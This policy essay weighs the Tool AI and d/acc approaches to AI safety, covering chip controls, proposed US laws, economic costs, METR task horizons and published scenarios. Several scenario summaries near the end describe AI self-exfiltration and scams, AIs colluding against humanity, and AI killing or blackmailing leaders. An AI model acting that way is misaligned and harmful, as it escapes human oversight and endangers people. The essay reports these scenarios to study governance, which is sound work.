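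In his essay, Buterin considers other approaches to safety for people who worry more than he does about superintelligence and open weights. According to EconoTimes, he proposes a "transparent sandbox", which would keep parts of a model in different countries so that no organisation held all of it. For example, Switzerland, Singapore and Canada could each host a third of the model's layers. Every piece of text would have to pass through all three, and any one country could stop the model by switching off its part.

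Running a model divided among three sites in different countries would be slow. If each word took a quarter of a second to pass through all three sites, a 1,000-word answer would take about four minutes. The countries would also have to trust that whoever trained the model had not kept a complete copy. A model can't be both divided and open, because anyone could reassemble it once all the parts were public. Buterin's alternatives of dividing a model and publishing it therefore suit different models, and somebody has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

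### Chips, bills and the Paris Call

Governments have more power over chips than over published models, because a terabyte of parameters can cross a border in a couple of hours on a fast connection. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points. American officials would also face a legal obstacle. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

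A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. For the same reason, a register for a compute cap would have to record who uses each chip as well as where it is.

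*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That supports Aguirre's view that whoever controls chips can slow AI development. But the rule is aimed at China and leaves American companies free to race, so Chinese officials may well suspect that an American proposal for a compute cap is aimed at China too. The rule is also bad for d/acc in the short term, because it could slow the laboratories that publish most of the strongest open models.

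Members of Congress have proposed limits on American companies as well. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the newsletter Transformer (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act began mainly as a national version of state rules on reporting and safety plans. Its revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Aguirre wants the riskiest systems to need approval before training, because a company could use a dangerous system internally without releasing it.

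The SAFE AI Act comes closest to his proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended harm, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three proposals would give a single national regulator considerable power. Supporters of d/acc might accept this more readily if courts and outside groups could check the regulator's decisions.

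International agreement is further behind. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The agreement has the variety of members that Duettmann wants, but it lacks the limits and the means of checking them.

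### The enforcement that d/acc needs

Supporters of d/acc say much more about building defences than about making people use them. Yet a careless DNA supplier or a company that leaves its servers unprotected endangers people who never dealt with it. Buterin favours making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would need investigators, courts and probably compulsory insurance. His emergency cut in computing power would need many of the same chip records as Aguirre's permanent cap.

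Buterin also accepts some direct limits on AI. CryptoSlate reports that he supports stricter rules for large models than for small ones and wants people to oppose anyone who rushes towards superintelligence. The table compares the powers each proposal would require. Several entries are inferences from the proposals.

| Power | Tool AI | d/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Track advanced chips | Permanently, to enforce the caps | Before an emergency, so that a cut would work |
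| Stop a training run | Whenever it breaks the rules | During an emergency, or if a large model breaks stricter rules |
| Prevent publication of a model | If the model is powerful | If it helps attackers more than defenders |
| Make DNA suppliers check orders | Useful against misuse of narrow tools | Essential |
| Make owners secure their computers | Useful against stolen models | Essential |
| Restrain a company that gets far ahead | Mostly through the ban on AGI | Essential, but d/acc has no settled method |

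Restraining a leader may be the hardest of these tasks, because a small advantage can grow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that competitors keep the same relative power if they all grow exponentially at the same rate. Suppose one laboratory has 110 units of capability and another has 100. If both double every year, the first stays 10 per cent ahead. But if better AI speeds up research, the leader may grow faster. Suppose each laboratory's yearly growth multiple is proportional to its capability, so that the one with 100 units doubles in the first year while the one with 110 grows 2.2 times. The lead then reaches 21 per cent after one year, 46 per cent after two and 114 per cent after three.

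Governments usually deal with companies that have too much power through competition law, which works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and it took almost four years for a judge to rule that the company had broken the law.

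## What each proposal gives up in benefits

Even if governments enforce limits on AI perfectly, people lose some benefits, such as cures that the prohibited systems could have found. Supporters of Tool AI reply that people can get many, perhaps most, of the benefits of AGI without building it. The evidence for this is strongest in medicine and weakest in mathematics.

### Medicine with narrow systems

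Over five decades, biologists worked out the shapes of roughly 190,000 proteins by experiment, often spending months or years on one. In 2022 DeepMind published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million. AlphaFold would meet even the strictest supporter's standard for Tool AI, but it was built when general models were poor at science, so its success doesn't show that narrow systems still have an advantage over general ones.

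In a newer Swedish trial, about 106,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or with two radiologists and no AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

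Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help more women, since some tumours grow too slowly to do harm. A better measure is the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings, which tend to be the dangerous ones. That number was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance. The saving in labour is clearer, as interim results showed that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do.

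Specialised AI systems helped chemists develop rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, by helping them choose a target protein and design a molecule to act on it. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. Phase 3 trials are the large trials that usually come before approval, which the lead investigator expects to take another three to four years if all goes well. An AGI might have designed the molecule sooner, but patients would have taken just as long to respond to it.

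That delay limits AGI's potential advantage in medicine but doesn't remove it. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a more capable system could predict which drugs would work and raise the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments.

### What the mathematical results required

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a sheet of paper. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős found a grid that gives slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the largest possible count is *n* to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows.

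OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had proved him wrong. The model found arrangements in which the power stays above 1 by a fixed amount, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that this amount can be 0.014. The company describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner that was not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to software that searches through proof strategies.

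The model also needed little help. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) say in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that it produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the explanation with another OpenAI system's help. The nine mathematicians checked the proof and found a simpler version. OpenAI's staff had chosen the problem, along with others by Erdős, and according to Scientific American they simply asked the model whether he was right. A model used this way is very close to the kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind in 2012.

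The model's generality seems to have mattered a great deal. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which mathematicians developed for very different purposes, and a system trained only on geometry would probably not have tried it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) contrasts the model with DeepMind's specialised 2024 systems, which reached silver-medal standard in a competition for school students.

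AlphaEvolve, a more recent DeepMind system, is a partial exception. It uses a general language model, but only to write programs that other software scores. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

Organisation can make up for some lack of ability. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, they passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next, and arrived at the central idea of OpenAI's proof. This resembles Drexler's collection of limited services. But unlike OpenAI's team, the researchers already knew the problem had a solution.

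The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, required more than a single answer. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how prime numbers are spread out. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on one line. Until this year, mathematicians had proved this for only 41.6 per cent of them.

In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. An employee who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the whole problem. Its first 650 ideas failed. On its second attempt, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of programs and checked one another's work. The employee mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

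Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. About three months later, on 20 November, its mathematician Levent Alpöge released one that he had found with Claude. In an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he started from two ideas that had worked in a simpler problem and guided Claude to a setting where they might work again, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that Alpöge put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages. He published it as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

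The table shows the most restrictive version of Tool AI that would have allowed each result.

| Result | System | What people did | Most restrictive version that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's protein shapes | Specialised | Decided how to use the predictions | Narrow systems only |
| Swedish breast screening | Specialised | Read every scan and made the diagnosis | Narrow systems only |
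| Rentosertib | Specialised | Made the drug and ran the trials | Narrow systems only |
| Unit distance disproof | General | Chose the problem, checked and simplified the proof | General systems that do not act |
| August result on the zeta function | General, with about 60 copies | Set the goal, encouraged the model, checked the proof | Supervised autonomy |
| Riemann hypothesis | General | Chose the approach and guided the search | Probably supervised autonomy |

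A rule that allowed only narrow systems would have prevented the year's biggest results in mathematics. A rule that allowed general systems as long as they stayed passive would, in principle, have allowed the unit distance result. But a programmer could put OpenAI's model into a loop like the baker's, so Aguirre's scheme might classify it as an agent and require much stronger guarantees. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't publish how much computing power they use to train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether his caps would have ruled those models out.

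Supervised autonomy would give up the least. If a person had spent 30 seconds approving each of Claude's 2,400 commands, the checks would have added 20 hours to a day and a half of work, a short delay for a result that mathematicians had pursued for decades. The model could also have worked unchecked on an isolated computer, though someone would first have had to supply the papers it downloaded.

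Mathematics makes supervision unusually easy because a computer can check the answer and a wrong one harms nobody. AI's success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to how well it can do other work. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, AGI is further away than these proofs imply, and limiting agents would sacrifice fewer benefits in the near future.

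### The economic gap between tools and agents

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, has tried to put a figure on what the whole economy would lose. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can also replace them. His model describes output in the two worlds like this:

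Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1−α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^(1−α)

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents, and *ω* is how much work each does compared with a person. Sytsma sets *α*, which measures the importance of capital, at 0.35. If an economy with 100 workers adds 300 agents that each do one person's work, its labour quadruples and output rises to about 2.5 times its original level, even before it buys more machines. Tools can't add workers, but they help researchers improve *A*.

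Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. On average, the economy grew by 1.8 per cent a year without AI, 2.0 per cent with tools and 5.8 per cent with agents. By 2045, tools had made it 3 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, while agents had made it 3.7 times as large. Tools therefore added only about 1 per cent as much output as agents did.

The result depends heavily on how the model defines a tool. Sytsma's tools raise output only by speeding up research, so an accountant who does twice as much work with AI adds nothing directly. They are also narrow systems, which leaves out models like the one that answered Erdős's question. He assumes that agents are at least as productive as people, cause no harm and face no public opposition. A few extreme runs also raise the average growth rate with agents above the median of 4.6 per cent. Sytsma presents the two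 worlds as outer limits rather than predictions.

Most of the gain also arrives late. In most runs the two economies take 10 to 15 years to diverge clearly, and Sytsma discounts future output by 8 per cent a year. He calculates that Tool World would need other advantages, such as greater safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's output to make up for what it loses by 2045. The higher figure applies to the least risk-averse planner.

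That loss is not large if agents might cause a catastrophe. For the least cautious planner, Agent World is worth about 23 per cent more than Tool World. Under the formula Sytsma uses for attitudes to risk, a 10 per cent chance that agents would destroy the economy at the outset would cancel that advantage, even without counting the lives lost. A more cautious planner would accept less risk. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could still reasonably choose agents.

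Sytsma's results are less encouraging for a compromise. Growth rose dramatically only in runs where agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, and it barely changed when they made up less than a quarter. If that is right, a country that kept people involved in most research would give up much of the gain, although it might still get the mathematical proofs.

### Wages and jobs

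Supporters of Tool AI often argue that tools raise the value of human work, while agents replace it. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour. If software lets her do twice as much, each hour of her time is worth more to her employer. But if an agent can do the same work for $3 an hour, employers have no reason to pay her more than $3.

Tools can destroy jobs as well. If every bookkeeper does twice as much work and customers want only 20 per cent more bookkeeping, employers need 40 per cent fewer bookkeepers. Tools raise employment in a trade only if lower prices bring in enough new customers. The radiologists in Sweden had 44 per cent less reading to do, and a health service could use the time saved to screen more women, or it could employ fewer radiologists.

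Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks AI's effect on wages depends on how quickly automation advances relative to investment. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), he and Donghyun Suh divide work into tasks and assume that machines take over the simpler ones first. Automation lowers wages by pushing people into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making each worker more productive. If automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

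This supports Tool AI in one respect, since a lasting limit on AI would keep some tasks for people. But it also implies that the speed and extent of automation matter more than whether a product is a tool or an agent. A thousand narrow tools that each automated one task could lower wages as surely as a general agent.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the years up to 2030. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of office work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and about a tenth of a point to unemployment. The paper also considers scenarios of substantial and extreme change. Anthropic's research institute published the paper and is one of Korinek's listed affiliations, so he has ties to a company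 that sells agents. He also contributed to the Tool AI scenario.

Economists disagree about which of these futures is likely. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reduces the dispute to how soon AI will do many tasks reliably and how quickly new jobs will appear. It puts Korinek among "the alarmed" and Daron Acemoglu, who expects slower change, among "the patient". The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes two futures in which AI matches most people at most intellectual tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work and the economy booms, while the other involves severe disruption.

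The disruption to jobs has been small so far. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than a month earlier. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The bank also estimated that data-centre construction employed 319,000 more people than it would have if the earlier trend had continued.

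These figures don't count people whom companies never hired, and they may include cuts that some employers blamed on AI but would have made anyway. The figures also aren't a test of the argument about agents, because today's agents can do many tasks but few entire jobs.

### What local protection costs

Supporters of d/acc don't ask people to give up useful AI, though they do ask for a delay to the most advanced systems. The benefits d/acc gives up are lost mainly through duplication. Suppose each of 100 towns has a 2 per cent chance of needing an emergency generator on any given day. If each town buys its own, they need 100. If they share, and their emergencies are unrelated, seven are enough on about 99.9 per cent of days. But if one storm cuts the power everywhere, sharing leaves 93 towns without a generator. The 93 extra generators are a form of insurance against such disasters, though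 they look wasteful the rest of the time.

Storing electricity has the same drawback. Suppose a battery costs $200 for each kilowatt-hour it holds and lasts 15 years. If a town uses it every day, each kilowatt-hour it delivers costs about 4 cents. If the town reserves part of the battery for a long blackout once a year, each kilowatt-hour from that part costs about $13. In his comments on the Foresight Institute's scenarios, Denkenberger points to cheaper ways to store several days of power on a large scale, such as compressing air or pumping water uphill. These save money by serving a whole region, so the town would again depend on someone else. He also favours using electric cars as backup, which costs less because people have already paid for the batteries.

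He calls indoor farms that rely on lamps "very inefficient and expensive", and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose lamps turn 60 per cent of their electricity into light, crops turn 5 per cent of that light into plant matter, and people can eat half of the plant. Growing one person's food then takes about 160 kilowatt-hours a day, more than five times what an average American home uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $16 a day. About $16 also buys enough wheat at wholesale prices to supply one person's calories for three months, so a town that wanted protection against hunger would do much better to build a grain store.

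Small nuclear reactors are expensive for a different reason. As a rule of thumb, engineers expect the cost of a plant to rise with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a reactor with a hundredth of the output costs about a sixteenth as much, so it requires roughly six times the investment per unit of electricity. Making many identical reactors in factories might reduce the difference. Denkenberger sees potential for small reactors in places like remote parts of Alaska, which have to ship in diesel, but doubts that they can compete with ordinary bulk power.

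Protecting privacy can also slow computing. Homomorphic encryption lets a company calculate with a patient's records without decrypting them. In 2021, the head of a DARPA programme to speed it up estimated that such calculations were about a million times slower than ordinary ones. The technology has improved since then, but it is still far too slow to run large AI models routinely. Chips that keep data in a sealed area are a faster alternative, usually slowing the work by only a few per cent, but their users have to trust the manufacturer.

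### Protection that nobody buys

Some defences would be worth far more than they cost, yet nobody buys them. Suppose better ventilation for an office costs $10,000. It would save the employer $6,000 in sick leave and save $20,000 for the families and fellow passengers the staff would otherwise have infected. Society would gain $16,000, but the employer would lose $4,000, so it keeps the old system.

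Vaccine factories have the same problem on a larger scale. The economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Tan estimated in 2022 that spending $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year after that would prepare the world to vaccinate 70 per cent of its people within six months of a new outbreak. They expected the benefits to exceed the costs by hundreds of billions of dollars, but no government or group of governments has paid for the whole programme.

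Time's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues that society can safely spread powerful AI widely if it first protects itself against extreme threats. On this view, spending on defences such as vaccines and secure software also makes wider access to AI possible. The essay says this AI should be "a motorcycle for the mind" instead of a replacement for workers.

### Who bears the cost

The people who lose most from a limit on AI are patients whose treatment arrives too late and people in poor countries who would have gained most from faster growth, and they may never know it. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would halve that number, each year of delay would mean around 30 million more deaths. With just over eight billion people alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage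 points. Aguirre thinks the risk is large enough that the delay is easily worthwhile. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely would expect the delay to prevent few deaths compared with those 30 million.

Tool AI also has more obvious costs, which are lost sales for AI companies and higher prices for services in which a person has to check the machine's work. But the employees who do the checking keep their wages, at least while the limits last.

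With d/acc, people pay for protection before they know whether they will need it. Taxpayers fund the vaccine factory and residents pay for the town's battery, so a politician can easily cut the spending in a year without an emergency. Communities that can't afford local systems have to rely on shared defences such as vaccines and secure open-source software, which depend most on other people's money.

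## How much time each proposal needs and whether they can be combined

Building publicly funded defences and passing laws to keep AI a tool would both take years. The Foresight Institute's two scenarios run to 2035, which leaves time for both. But some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. If they are right, most of what Petrini and Erkers describe would come too late to prevent the dangers it is meant to address.

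### How fast AI is moving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task and then gives the same task to a model, which may need only minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time.

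In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days.

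Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a system that works unsupervised. METR fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *k* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's original 2025 study, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their 50 per cent horizon, which makes *k* about 0.86. If that still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. The last figure is rough because it lies at the far end of the curve, but it suggests that human checks will remain useful for a while.

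The horizons may also be overestimated, because nobody knows exactly how long each task takes people. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, and could not rule out a cut of 60 per cent. Such errors make little difference to the dates, because at the current rate of progress, growth in the horizons would offset a 30 per cent cut in under two months and a 60 per cent cut in under five.

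A more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble ordinary work. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because software can check the answers. METR also tried tasks that need judgement. Its staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

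*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures OpenAI has published on its own researchers' use of agents. Agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. The first figure implies a 50 per cent horizon of just under three hours, about a ninth of METR's best result. At METR's rate of growth, the horizon for research work inside OpenAI would reach that result in about a year.

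The gap is much wider for reliable work. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees. He estimates that extrapolating METR's results gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data. On METR's trend, the horizon would grow by that factor in two years, but Naam argues that real work is improving more slowly and falling further behind. He had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be well ahead.

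Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They start from a heavily redacted study in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, so a year's work takes about seven months. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company that had reached this point would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a slightly later target of March 2028 for an automated researcher working under human supervision.

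Naam and Lifland could both be largely right. AI that is too unreliable for most offices might still speed up AI research, where computers can check many of the results and the staff know the models well. Slow progress in ordinary work is therefore weak evidence that governments have until 2035.

### How long laws and defences take

Governments have occasionally agreed on treaties quickly. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been discussing a ban for years, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Countries negotiating an AI treaty could have the same trouble agreeing on inspections to detect hidden training runs.

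Manufacturers can also set up factories quickly when the basics are in place. BioNTech bought a plant in Marburg, Germany, in September 2020 and was making Covid vaccine there by the following February, helped by the trained staff and equipment that came with the plant. Moderna took about two years to build a new vaccine factory in Melbourne.

Replacing the world's encryption takes much longer. The American standards agency NIST asked for candidate methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. In 2025, Britain's cybersecurity agency set 2035 as the date for completing the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the American government and eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, are now urging people to move faster.

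The table shows how much task lengths would grow during each of these periods if they kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Process | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the Marburg vaccine plant | 5 months | 2.6 times |
| Starting most measures in the proposed SAFE AI Act, once passed | 18 months | 32 times |
| Building the Melbourne vaccine factory | 2 years | 100 times |
| From the ozone discovery to a signed treaty | 28 months | 220 times |
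| From proposal to law for the EU's AI Act | 39 months | 1,800 times |
| Britain's plan for replacing encryption | 10 years | Too large to mean anything |

The trend is unlikely to last through the longer periods. An 1,800-fold increase would raise the horizon from 27 hours to about 24 years of full-time work, and METR has no tasks that could test this. But even if progress slowed to half its current rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in the time it takes to build one vaccine factory.

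AI could shorten some of these processes. It can write and check secure code, and it might help engineers design a factory, but it can do much less to speed up legislation or construction.

### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others described a race in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superhuman AI by 2027. In the disastrous ending, AI quietly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases, triggers them all at once and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin replied that July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* to add comments.

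Buterin's main objection was that in the scenario, the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely change. Yet in the same scenario, medicine advances far enough to cure cancer before the end comes. Buterin argued that a civilisation capable of this could also clean its air, detect new diseases early and produce treatments fast. He thought AI would also help defend against hackers, and that people could use their own AI systems to warn them about manipulation. He concluded that spreading defensive technology widely would be wiser than helping one company or country win the race.

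The objection exposes a real weakness in the story, but it doesn't adequately account for the time needed to install defences after people invent them. One laboratory can discover a cure, but a country that began fitting air filters in 2027, at 5 per cent of its buildings a year, would have reached only 15 per cent by 2030. The scenario's many robots might speed up installation, but by then the hostile AI controls them.

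In "AI 2027", governments gradually let AI run their factories and armed forces, and a defence can't protect people if the attacker operates it. Buterin's argument therefore works only if people keep control of enough equipment and computing power to protect themselves. A fast race makes that harder, because anyone who refuses the leading AI's help falls behind.

Having several powerful AIs might not help either. In the scenario, the American and Chinese systems make a deal at humanity's expense. Buterin hopes that many AIs will balance one another, but this requires some of them to stay loyal to people even when they would gain more from a deal with the other AIs.

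Buterin acknowledged that his argument becomes stronger the later superhuman AI arrives. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect it soon and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. On this question, they and Buterin disagree more about how much time is left than about how valuable it is.

### The two proposals in five different futures

Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so it helps to consider how each proposal would fare under different conditions. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, each with two endings. It does not assess Tool AI or d/acc, so the judgements below are inferences from its scenarios.

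In the plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data, agents struggle with long tasks, and people get something close to Tool AI without passing a law. Aguirre's training cap would do some harm here, because it would block the largest models, which pass 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 and prove fairly harmless. In the better ending, cheap AI runs on people's own phones and laptops, as Buterin would like. In the worse one, a breakthrough revives progress, and the company OmniAI publishes a capable model but withholds the software that would make it an agent. Volunteers soon write that software themselves, and a research group then removes the model's safeguards. OmniAI urges everyone to improve their security, but few do, and criminals attack shops and local councils. The open model arrives before the defences, and small businesses end up paying the makers of closed models for protection,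 much as spam drove people to a few big email providers.

Tool AI offers less against the dominance of large companies. In that future, agents transform office work but still need human oversight, so a supporter of supervised autonomy might find the technology acceptable, but five American companies control it. Compute caps would not reduce their control, and liability might increase it, because fear of lawsuits is one reason developers stop publishing their best models. D/acc does better. In one ending, the European Union requires publicly funded models to be open, which gives customers an alternative to the five companies. In the other, the United States blocks large open training runs, and Europeans have no good substitute when American companies begin to suspend their services.

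Diplomacy, a scenario in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, is the best future for Tool AI, although it starts with an accident. In late 2027, an agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000 through scams and theft before anyone stops it. A treaty with licences and inspections follows only in late 2031. An earlier agreement between the United States and China restricts the release of powerful models but lets companies keep developing them internally. Aguirre's rule that the riskiest systems need approval before training would close that gap. In the scenario's worse ending, hardware for checking training runs isn't ready, and both governments begin to relax the limits. Supporters of d/acc could help protect laboratories from theft, but they would dislike the ban on large open models and the power of the few licensed companies.

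Tool AI fails in an arms race because countries cannot verify that their rivals are complying. China proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028, and the United States refuses because it has no way to check China's compliance. Better computer security might have slowed the race a year earlier by preventing China from stealing American models. But resilience can also keep a race going, as when backup generators limit the damage from China's attack on the power supply near American data centres. In the ending without a war, the two countries accept foreign auditors and hope to keep the peace for another two years, when tamper-proof chips could replace the existing ones. Both Aguirre's caps and Buterin's emergency brake would give governments a reason to order those chips before a crisis.

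A take-off, in which AI rapidly improves itself, leaves the least time for either proposal. In this scenario, researchers who suggest an experiment in September 2027 often learn that the AI has already run it, and by 2030 managers mostly approve what AI recommends. Tool AI's limits would have to be in force before then. D/acc would also be late, since governments require ultraviolet lamps in public buildings only after an attack. In 2029 terrorists use an open model without safeguards to design a virus, and a laboratory that doesn't screen its orders makes the DNA. Intelligence agencies detect the plot with their own AI, and a lockdown contains the outbreak.

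In the worst ending of the take-off, AI systems with clashing goals secretly agree to build a common successor. They kill some political leaders and blackmail others, which ultraviolet lamps cannot prevent. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the most dangerous progress would be a single leap, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, because whoever made it could find the next improvements before anyone else. It would be too late to start on either proposal after such a leap.

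### Limits first, defences second

The most obvious way to combine the proposals is to limit AI's autonomy to gain time, then use that time to build defences. This fits the view of the experts who saw Tool AI as an interim choice, and it addresses the objection critics raised to Buterin that d/acc was too slow.

How much time a limit gains depends on which laboratories it covers. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and its rivals have not stopped. A delay of a year or more would need rules that covered every leading laboratory.

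Even then, the slow work has to start early. Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would last one or two years. That could be long enough to build vaccine factories and change the encryption on the most important networks, but is far too short to clean the air in most buildings. A government that waited for the cut to begin before doing anything might also spend much of that time choosing contractors.

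The end of a pause needs planning as well. If companies kept buying chips for two years without using them fully, they could start much larger training runs on the day the limits ended. Raising the limits in steps would reduce that jump and let people check whether the new defences worked.

Some defences have to come first because the limits depend on them. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A cap that binds only American companies would then give little protection, because China could ignore it. Securing the laboratories against theft is a typical d/acc project, but Tool AI depends on it at least as much.

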